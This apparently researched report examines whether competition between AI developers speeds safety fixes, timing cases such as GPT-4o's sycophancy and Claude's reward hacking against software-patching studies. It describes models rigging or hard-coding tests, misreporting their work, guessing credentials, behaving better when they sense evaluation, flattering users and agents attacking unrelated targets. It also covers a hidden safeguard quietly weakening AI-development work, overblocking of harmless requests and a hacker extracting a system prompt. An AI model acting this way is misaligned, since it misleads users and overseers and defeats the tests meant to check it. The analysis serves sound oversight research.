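# Does competition between AI developers produce safety fixes, and how fast do slower companies follow?

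## The "race to the top" claim and what would test it

In AI policy, a "race to the top" happens when one company makes its AI safer and this puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. It is the opposite of a race to the bottom, where companies cut corners because their competitors do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used the phrase since 2023 to explain why people who worry about dangerous AI should build it. If the idea is right, competition between AI developers produces some of the safety improvements that most people expect to come from regulation.

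In April 2025 Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, responded to the idea in a post titled *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*. He agreed with much of it, including that companies hurry to fix an unreliable model when customers get upset. As an example, he quoted a chief executive who promised on a Sunday that fixes were coming, some of them that same day. OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model with a trust problem that spring, and Adler expected that whichever company found a remedy first would pressure the other to find one too.

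Adler denied that pressure on companies to be safer is enough, because it doesn't ensure that none of them acts unsafely. He called the challenge of getting all the relevant developers to adopt safe enough practices the "adoption problem". His example was the safety framework, which Anthropic often cites as proof that the race works. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. He therefore wanted the race paired with "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum practices that every frontier developer has to follow. He also noted that, to his knowledge, Anthropic had never claimed that a race to the top was enough, though press coverage sometimes left that impression.

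### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a company's public policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, credits the company with being first.

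The core of such a policy is an if-then rule. If a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train a more powerful one until certain safeguards are in place, as Anthropic's chief executive explained in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (November 2023). The "if" half is a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. The safeguards for that case include classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards)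 and guards against theft of the model.

Anthropic turned these protections on as a precaution in May 2025. It was hard to tell whether the condition that required them had been met. In its post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But those tests can't show that the risk is high either, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results while more powerful models came out. The same uncertainty makes it hard to measure the delay between a rival's model becoming dangerous and the rival adding safeguards.

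OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, has a Frontier AI Framework. xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, also has a framework. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek matter too, because a safeguard that only American companies use doesn't affect Chinese models.

### How Anthropic expects to move its rivals

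Anthropic has described at least two mechanisms under the one name, and they need different evidence.

In the original version of the claim, a company's own policy forbids it to train or sell its next model until the safeguards are ready, so its commercial ambition leads it to put money and engineers into building them. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that if all the frontier labs adopted such policies, competitive incentives would be "directly channeled into solving safety problems". This describes what happens after a rival adopts such a policy, but doesn't explain why it would adopt one. Anthropic has also weakened its own commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 the company made that promise conditional on what its competitors do.

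*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of the other mechanism, imitation under pressure. Rivals can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices also attract talented people, and rivals who lose those people take notice. When a recruit accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He reports that after a few such messages, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

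Amodei's account could well be true, and it is more specific than most statements of the idea. But it is weak evidence, because he names neither the practices nor the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but points out that job candidates have to fit Anthropic's culture, so they have a reason to cite the safety practice whether or not it swayed them. The rival may then overestimate how much the practice matters for hiring.

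Assessing its own record in 2026, Anthropic concluded that the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". Some companies also added similar bioweapon classifiers. Amodei had made a broader claim in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he recalled that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit". Meta took 17 months, so this was not true of every company. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had hoped reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but that the ambiguity of the tests mostly prevented this.

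In the same assessment, Anthropic counted new laws among the successes because California, New York and the European Union began to require published frameworks. The RSP may have contributed to those laws. But a company that publishes a framework because California requires it is meeting a legal minimum, the floor Adler describes, so its framework is weak evidence of whether rivals can lead each other to raise their standards.

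Amodei told the CFR audience that Anthropic also sometimes follows when another company does something great. Anthropic has since committed in writing to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it for about the same cost or effort as the competitor, or less. It won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

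Adler's remark on whether any of this is sufficient has held up. Amodei said in his UK summit remarks that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was asking for mandatory third-party testing and for government power to block a dangerous release. Anthropic now justifies its softer commitments with its own version of the adoption problem, arguing that if one company paused to add protections while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

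The disagreement is therefore about how strongly competition pushes companies toward safety, and with what downsides. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, claims more for competition than Anthropic does, arguing that the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Bores, a New York legislator who argues for regulation in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, claims the reverse, that a race to market puts a company at a disadvantage for being careful. Amodei accepts that the pressure against caution is "very real" and presents the race to the top as a way to counter it.

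He also concedes that the pull works best from the lead, but that leading speeds up the whole field. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written after leaving Anthropic, Zarkesh (2026) worries that believing the world is better off with Anthropic ahead makes it easier for people inside the company to justify compromising on safety to keep it there. Evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's safeguards wouldn't answer that worry, because the acceleration could still outweigh the copying.

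### Four questions

The claim is hard to disprove as a slogan because almost any improvement by anyone can count in its favour. It can be tested if it is split into separate questions that could have different answers.

1. *Do companies fix known faults fast?* The clock runs from the first complaints to a change that measurably reduces the fault. A stopgap can arrive much sooner. A company can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model) or roll back to an older version within days, and leave the cause where it was. A chief executive's promise of fixes "today" could mean either.

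2. *Did competition cause the fix?* A monopolist with angry customers would also have reasons to repair its product. In Adler's account only the last step, where one company's remedy puts pressure on the other, needs a rival at all. Journalists, employees, courts and legislators push too, and companies can share a source. Anthropic itself credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, with originating the idea of a responsible scaling policy, so a later company with a similar document may have been following ARC Evals.

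3. *Does the fix reach every company and product where the fault can do harm?* Adoption here means a company's first use of a fix anywhere. Universal adoption means its use by every relevant company, wherever the fault can do harm. A great deal of room lies between them. A company can truthfully announce a new classifier while running it on one model out of five.

4. *How long do followers take?* The simplest measure is the calendar lag, the time between the leader's adoption and the follower's, and Meta's 17 months is a figure of this kind. It can be unfair to a company whose models are too weak to need the safeguard yet. The alternative is to count from the day the follower's own model reached the dangerous capability, which is the capability-adjusted lag. By that measure a company that copied the leader within weeks can still be late, if its model was already dangerous.

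How much delay is tolerable depends on how fast the danger grows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast may be wrong, but if it is even roughly right, a company that takes 17 months to match a relevant safeguard would have it only after the danger had arrived.

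### Who notices the harm

The answers probably depend on who is harmed. Some faults harm the paying customer, who can complain or switch to a competitor. For example, a coding model might rig the tests so that broken code passes (a form of reward hacking), which wastes the user's time. Other faults harm people who never chose the product, such as the victims of a biological weapon that a company's model helped to make. Amodei describes a less lethal case from 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The attacks did minimal damage, but they harmed outsiders.

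The distinction isn't always clear. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, harms customers, yet some enjoy it. The distinction still matters because the mechanism Adler granted starts with an upset customer. With a bioweapon, there may be no complaint until it is far too late, and before then the customer's interest can favor weaker safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic's biological safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this to sell against the company. In this case, the same market pressure that leads companies to fix a coding assistant rewards looser safeguards.

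Switching models doesn't protect outsiders either. A programmer can escape a cheating model as soon as one competitor offers an honest one, but a hospital that fears a cyberattack gains much less from one careful developer, because the attacker chooses the model. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from general release between February and June 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. Constantin reports that by October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. So even a quick, well-documented fix for a fault that annoys users doesn't show whether competition protects outsiders.

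On the other side, there is some evidence that customers occasionally reward a company for a stand that does little for them personally. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Claude's maker rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. Recruits may care more than customers do about strangers, which would make Amodei's hiring story more relevant to catastrophic risks than sales figures are. Both effects are real, but they work through reputation, which depends on what people can see. A public fight with the Pentagon is easy to see, but very few recruits or customers could check whether a company's bioweapon filter covers all of its models or only the flagship.

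## Timing a fix after users complain

How fast a company fixed a fault depends a great deal on which two dates one subtracts. The same episode can honestly yield an answer of two days or of more than three months. To compare episodes, one has to write down the same dates for each, and six are usually enough:

1. *Release*: the day the company finished rolling out the faulty version.
2. *First complaints*: the earliest public reports of the fault from users or outside testers.
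3. *Admission*: the day the company acknowledged the fault in public.
4. *Stopgap*: the first change that limited the damage.
5. *Removal of the cause*: the release of a version that the company trained differently and that shows the fault less often on a test both versions took.
6. *Independent retest*: the first measurement of the new version by somebody outside the company.

The order can vary. A company that finds a fault in its own testing may admit it on release day, before any customer has noticed. Some events may not have happened yet, in which case we know only that the delay is longer than the time elapsed so far. The fifth date takes the most judgment, because companies seldom announce that they have removed a cause, and a new model differs from its predecessor in many ways.

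### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users posted many examples on social media. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, recalled asking for feedback on an outline and being told that the material was "absolutely pivotal".

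OpenAI watched the early usage over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. It had published a short explanation by 30 April and followed with a longer one on 2 May.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the fix. Goldman reports that in the old prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to try to match the user's vibe and tone. In the new one, OpenAI instructed it to be warm but honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

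Counting from the Friday, OpenAI took two days to ship its first stopgap and four to remove the faulty version from ChatGPT. Both figures are impressive for a product that 500 million people used every week. But the starting date is disputable. Goedecke wrote at the time, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, that people had been making fun of OpenAI's models for their sycophancy for months, and that the update had only made it worse. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while before the launch. If we count from those earlier complaints, the first stopgap took months. The rollback didn't resolve those complaints either, because it restored a model that people were already mocking.

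### Why OpenAI's tests favoured the faulty version

The fault came from training. OpenAI trains a base model on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, or liked by users, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

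OpenAI's April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 6, while they score 5 and 9 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained on the primary signal alone learns to be frank. Once the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by an average of 7.5 to 6.5, even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

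Before the release, OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. The new reward signal had just trained the model to get largely these same reactions, so a flattering model was likely to pass. A user who is told that a poor outline is brilliant gives it a thumbs-up right away and may never learn otherwise.

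None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy specifically, although its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against good test results and positive user feedback, released the update, and later described this as the wrong call. Within about a week, customer feedback had both supported the release and led to its withdrawal, because the small sample of users in the A/B test liked the model but many in the wider public complained.

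OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good. The second promise, if kept, probably matters more than the speed of the rollback, because it applies to faults that nobody has complained about yet.

### Was ChatGPT fixed?

OpenAI treated the rollback as a stopgap. In its short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it was still testing new fixes and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a trustworthy AI group at Stanford, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to training than a quick fix. Adler warned Goldman that a company can tell a model not to be sycophantic and end up teaching it to avoid sycophancy only "when it'll be obvious".

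Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) on 8 May, ten days after the rollback began. He complained that OpenAI hadn't run the right tests, and so didn't know that its model was acting against the company's own goals. He also wondered what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one, and feared that preventing such behaviour might be far harder than the world can currently manage. The missing test also makes a fix harder to time, because a company with no score from before an update can't compare the repaired model with the earlier one.

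A measured improvement came with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, 104 days after the faulty update had finished rolling out. On prompts meant to draw out flattery, the company reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. The higher figure belongs to a GPT-4o from after the rollback, so the rollback had left a good deal of flattery in place. (Many users promptly asked for GPT-4o back.)

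Later measurements are harder to compare. In 2026 Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its positions when challenged, and gave praise in proportion to merit. The classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations, a result reproduced in *Quoting Anthropic* (Willison, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic's automated audit found Claude Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than the company's earlier models. These measurements come from different companies and different kinds of conversation, so comparing 6% with 9% doesn't show which company is ahead.

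### Claude's habit of rigging tests

Reward hacking has a longer record with repeated measurements. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and disclosed the fault the same day in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model, published with the model. After several failed attempts to write a general solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the automatic tests that check whether code works, or wrote code that simply returned the answers those tests expected.

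Anthropic's automatic classifiers, not its users, found this behaviour in the training records. User testing had missed the behaviour, which was rare in normal use. Anthropic partly fixed it before launch, so the admission and the first fix both came before any public complaint. Complaints followed anyway, and in early May *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) reported that many programmers still rated Claude 3.7 below its predecessor because of its odd behaviour.

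At launch, Anthropic also advised programmers, as a stopgap, to add a line to the system prompt asking for robust, general solutions and to watch for warning signs such as unexpected changes to test files. Later measurements suggest that the added line had little effect.

Those measurements are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the company released on 22 May 2025. To address the cause, Anthropic had improved its monitoring of training, closed loopholes in its training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises), and made the instructions there match the behaviour it rewarded. It then compared the models on three kinds of test.

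*Hack-prone tasks* are hard coding problems that can be solved honestly, but on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown some tendency to cheat. Anthropic used a classifier to check the model's work for cheating. Anthropic also ran the finished code against hidden tests, which catch code that works only on the tests the model could see.

*Impossible tasks* have no honest solution, because Anthropic planted a bug in a test or left out a component that the program needs. The right response is to tell the user about the problem. Anthropic ran these tasks twice, with and without an extra instruction not to hard-code answers and to report any faulty test.

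The third kind is a count of cheating in two of the environments that Anthropic used for training.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone tasks, classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Hack-prone tasks, hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with anti-hack instruction | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
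| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

The improvement looks bigger in some rows than in others. Anthropic's headline figure was an average drop in hard-coding of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4, and the first row shows an even larger improvement. But Anthropic chose those tasks because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cheated on them, and almost any other model would look somewhat better on a list of one model's failures. The impossible tasks weren't chosen that way, and the new models still cheated on them about half the time.

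The clearest change was in how the models responded to instructions. One impossible task was to write a function that computes integrals, with a test that expected 0.1526 where the right answer is about 0.8427. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct function, saw the test fail, and added a special case that returned the wrong number, even when the user had explicitly forbidden this. Without that instruction, Opus 4 also forced the test to pass, but it mentioned that the expected value looked wrong. With the instruction, it kept the correct function and reported the faulty test. Claude 4 was therefore a much better product for programmers who knew to forbid special cases, but only moderately better for those who didn't.

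The table uses corrected figures. Anthropic first reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of the impossible tasks when given the instruction, but the true figure was 19%. The company published the right number on 5 August, 75 days after the release, and corrected the original card on 2 September. The caption under the corrected table still credits the instruction with a more than ninefold reduction for Opus 4, although a drop from 51% to 19% is slightly less than threefold. Anyone who assessed this fix in June 2025 would have overrated it because the correct figure had not yet been published.

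### Whether Anthropic's fix hurried OpenAI

These dates also allow a rough check of Adler's prediction that one company's fix would push the other to act faster. On 16 April, OpenAI released o3, which sometimes claimed to have done work it had not done. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it reported deception in 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model, down from 4.8% for o3.

Anthropic therefore went first, releasing its better model 87 days after the faulty one. OpenAI's came 77 days later, 113 days after o3. This timing roughly fits Adler's prediction, but it would look much the same if neither company had paid any attention to the other, because both shipped the repair with their next big model, and a big model takes months to build. Anthropic can't have been responding to an OpenAI remedy, since its classifiers had caught the problem before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was on sale. The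 evidence for Adler would be much stronger if OpenAI had visibly brought a release forward after 22 May or had repaired o3 itself.

The two companies also measured different things. Deception about one's own work overlaps with rigging a test, but a model can rig a test openly, as Opus 4 did with the integral. In September 2025, Anthropic published results from a common test in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had run an automated audit of misaligned behaviour on its own and its rivals' models, using 111 starting scenarios, with models from three companies conducting the interviews and grading them. Sonnet 4.5 was rated the lowest risk, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic warned that unrealistic scenarios added uncertainty of perhaps five percent to the comparison. On that broad measure, the companies were close to level about seven months after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.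 Adler's mechanism could produce this result, but so could two laboratories working on the same obvious problem.

### Reward hacking up to November 2026

Anthropic kept testing its models on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), gives cheating rates on impossible coding problems of 45% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Mythos Preview. Compared with the earlier 78% and 51%, this looks like a steady decline over fourteen months, though the tasks may have changed. The rates with an anti-hack instruction are less encouraging, because Claude 4's best feature, how easily instructions could steer it, did not reliably carry over. With the instruction, Opus 4.6 still cheated on 37.5% of the coding problems, compared with 19% for Opus 4. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%)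 than without it (24%).

Anthropic reported a different measure in its *System Card* (2026) for its September 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable is for the general public and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic counted how often a model in training earned reward by looking for answers outside the task's own materials. In a large group of coding environments, the rate was about 0.06%, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for every earlier model it tested, back to Opus 4.6. The new model also lied about its own work less often than Opus 4.6 (0.18% of episodes, compared with 0.59%).

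These rates of rewarded cheating are tiny, but attempts to cheat were much more common. On the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models, the classifier flagged attempts in 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end. A low rate of rewarded cheating therefore reflects well-built environments as much as an honest model.

The fault has also appeared in new places. Some training tasks required the model to operate a computer through its screen, and a few of these opened on a login page without supplying a password. Training on those few rewarded models for guessing credentials. When Anthropic then built new tasks with a login wall, every Claude model it tried guessed credentials every time. On other new computer-use tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated in about 15% of cases. Anthropic audited all its computer-use environments, found that around half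 encouraged cheating or left room for it, and removed those from future training until it could improve them.

Anthropic explained that it had checked these environments with older, weaker models, which couldn't find the loopholes that the new one found. If that is the usual pattern, each more capable model can find exploits that its predecessor missed, and the company has to remove the cause of reward hacking again.

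Independent retests have become much quicker. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, peralice, a tester at Goodhart Labs, published results from tasks that tempt a model to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best, about 30%. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated at all on most tasks, and peralice briefly thought Anthropic might have solved the straightforward kind of reward hacking.

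peralice looked more closely at the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating and found that Fable 5.2 had described numbers that differed from the ones in its code. The model's false account was so plausible that the grader had seemed to be mistaken. In a second experiment, peralice took a task on which Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time and added a sentence to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%). This was a couple of days' work on a few environments, and peralice calls it very tentative.

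If it holds up, the sixth date on the list loses some of its value, since a retest can only detect a fault that the model shows during the retest. Anthropic's own figures are consistent with it. Its researchers examine a model's internal activity for signs that the model treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether part of any drop in measured cheating since 2025 comes from models behaving better when they think they are being tested.

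### Two complaints about Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and customers objected to two of its safeguards. The first limited the model's effectiveness on requests such as building the systems that train large language models, because Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up AI development. According to the system card, this safeguard, unlike the others, "will not be visible to the user". A commenter quoted that line in Hacker News' *System Card* thread within an hour of the card's appearance there.

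By Anthropic's figures, the limit affected only 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepted that the low rate was good. But it argued that many more customers would now suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd, and that this worry could do more damage than the limit itself.

On 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic recorded in the card that it had changed the safeguard. The restriction remains but is no longer secret, and the safeguard now hands the request to an Opus model, as the others do. Anthropic could move this fast because it only had to change how a safeguard behaved and didn't have to retrain anything.

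The second complaint was that Fable 5 blocked too much. Anthropic had admitted this on launch day in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests, and the company promised to reduce the errors as quickly as it could. Requests that triggered them went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so most customers still got an answer. The blocking affected scientists much more than the overall rate suggests. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th.

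Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July, the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* concludes that it addressed some of the complaints but not all. Fable 5.1 arrived on 1 September. Anthropic reported that it raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch but still blocked more often than Opus 5. Anthropic deliberately kept a wide margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. This episode belongs in a separate category from the others because the customers wanted a weaker safeguard.

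In all four episodes, the delay was more closely related to the kind of change the company had to make than to the number of complaints. Changes to prompts and filters took days, while new models took months.

| Episode | Clock starts | Days to a stopgap | Days to a better model | Fault remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 25 April 2025 | 2 (system prompt), 4 (rollback) | 104 (GPT-5) | Under 6% of replies to prompts that invite flattery |
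| Claude 3.7 Sonnet rigs tests | 24 February 2025 | 0 (suggested prompt, probably of little use) | 87 (Claude 4) | 51% on impossible tasks; 37.5% for Mythos Preview in 2026 |
| Fable 5 hides a limit on AI development work | 9 June 2026 | 2 (visible handover to an Opus model) | No new model needed | The limit stays, but users can see it |
| Fable 5 blocks harmless requests | 9 June 2026 | 0 (answers from Opus 4.8) | 45 (Opus 5), 84 (Fable 5.1) | Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless requests |

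## Telling whether competition caused a fix

These dates show how long each company took to act, but not why. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it faced competition from Anthropic and Google, but it was also being ridiculed online and had shipped a model that broke OpenAI's own published rules. Either the ridicule or the broken rules might have been enough to prompt the withdrawal. Competition caused the fix only if OpenAI would have acted later or less thoroughly without rivals, and we can't observe what it would have done without them.

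To separate the effect of competition from the effects of press coverage, lawsuits, regulators and a company's own research, we need many similar faults that differ in how much competition the company faced. AI doesn't offer enough cases yet, but ordinary software does. When a company learns of a security flaw in its product, it writes a patch, a small update that fixes the flaw. Researchers often know when the company learned of the flaw and when it patched it, and they have hundreds of cases to compare.

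### Several companies with the same flaw

Products from different companies often contain the same flaw, for instance because the companies used the same code. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, compared how long vendors took to patch a flaw according to how many other vendors shared it. They counted direct rivals, which sell in the same market, separately from non-rivals.

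If companies patch faster when they share a flaw with a rival than when they share it with a non-rival, the difference is a reasonable estimate of what competition adds. Suppose two database companies and a printer company share a flaw. When any of them releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, which endangers the other companies' customers. All three therefore have a reason to hurry, whether or not they compete. The database companies have a further reason, because customers can compare how fast they repaired similar products and punish the slower one.

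The study found that both kinds of company speed up patching. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* by Arora, Forman and colleagues, an early version from a 2005 workshop, estimated the effects. The threat that another vendor's patch would reveal the flaw brought a patch forward by about 24 days, and competition for customers did so by 52 days on average. Vendors also patched about 2.5 days earlier for each 10% increase in a product's sales. These figures are best treated as rough because they are five years older than the published article.

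This is good evidence for the mechanism that Adler described, at least where a fault affects several products at once. But vendors that share code may also be able to share the repair, which would be easiest for companies with similar products. Some of the 52 days could therefore come from copying rather than fear of losing customers.

### Why browser makers patched faster with fewer rivals

*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017), a study of web browsers, seems to show the reverse. It covers 586 cases from 2007 to 2016 in which one of three bug-hunting programs reported a flaw to the maker of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Safari or Chrome. The makers took 100 days on average to release a patch, and the slowest took 302.

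Jo counted the browsers that held more than 0.5% of the market when each flaw became known, which ranged from four to eight. After allowing for the flaw's severity and type, the software's age, the company responsible and the trend over time, a patch arrived about 5 days sooner with one fewer competitor. Jo repeated the analysis with data from 2009 to 2018 in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024) and again found that a more concentrated market can speed up patching.

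Jo explains the result with a simple model. Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money from each user's web traffic. Each of *n* companies decides how much to invest in security. Some users never switch, and the rest divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to how secure each one is. If the cost of security rises with the square of its level, every company ends up choosing the level

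*s* = √[(1 − *B*) × (*n* − 1)/*n*² × *a*/*φ*]

where *B* is the share of users who never switch, *a* is the revenue from each user and *φ* reflects how expensive security is.

A monopolist invests nothing, since it already has all the users. The level is highest with two companies and falls as more enter, to about a third lower with eight. In a crowded market, each company has a small share, and the same improvement wins it fewer new users. Loyal customers also weaken the incentive. If half of all users refuse to switch, every company's security is 29% lower than if all were willing.

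The data partly support the point about loyalty. Browsers with at least 40% or 50% of the market seemed to get patches more slowly, but this result was statistically significant with only one of Jo's two methods.

The 5-day figure is less reliable than one would expect from the number of cases, partly because three quarters of them concern Internet Explorer. All browsers also faced the same number of competitors at any given time, so Jo had to compare different periods. Other changes in the browser market that coincided with changes in the number of competitors could have contributed to the result. The sample also leaves out flaws that nobody ever patched. These would be censored cases, meaning that only a minimum delay is known, and competition could matter most for them.

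The two results are compatible even if we take both at face value, because the studies define competition differently. Arora and colleagues treat a company as facing competition when a rival has the same flaw to repair, while Jo treats competition as increasing with the number of companies that divide the market. A company may well hurry when customers can watch a rival repair the same flaw, yet invest less in security overall when it has seven competitors than when it has two. The studies also cover different products and years, with Arora and colleagues looking at a wide range of software from 2000 to 2003 and Jo at one kind of free product over a decade.

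If this reading is right, adding more AI developers wouldn't necessarily speed up fixes. It would matter more whether customers can see two developers dealing with the same fault at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic came fairly close to this situation in early 2025, when they had trouble with models that lied and rigged tests.

Fast patching also doesn't mean that the product was safe to begin with. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006), a theoretical paper, points out that a vendor can send the same patch to a million customers at almost no extra cost, so in a large market it has an incentive to release a buggier product early and repair it later. In the paper's model, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs. A company that is always first to fix its faults may have so many because it rushed to release.

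### The effect of publicity and legislation

A company with no rivals may still hurry once the public knows about a fault. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied the effect of public disclosure using records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated the chance that a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch would do so at any given moment. Disclosure made that chance nearly two and a half times as high. To illustrate, a vendor with a 1% chance of patching each day takes 100 days on average, while one with a 2.5% chance takes 40.

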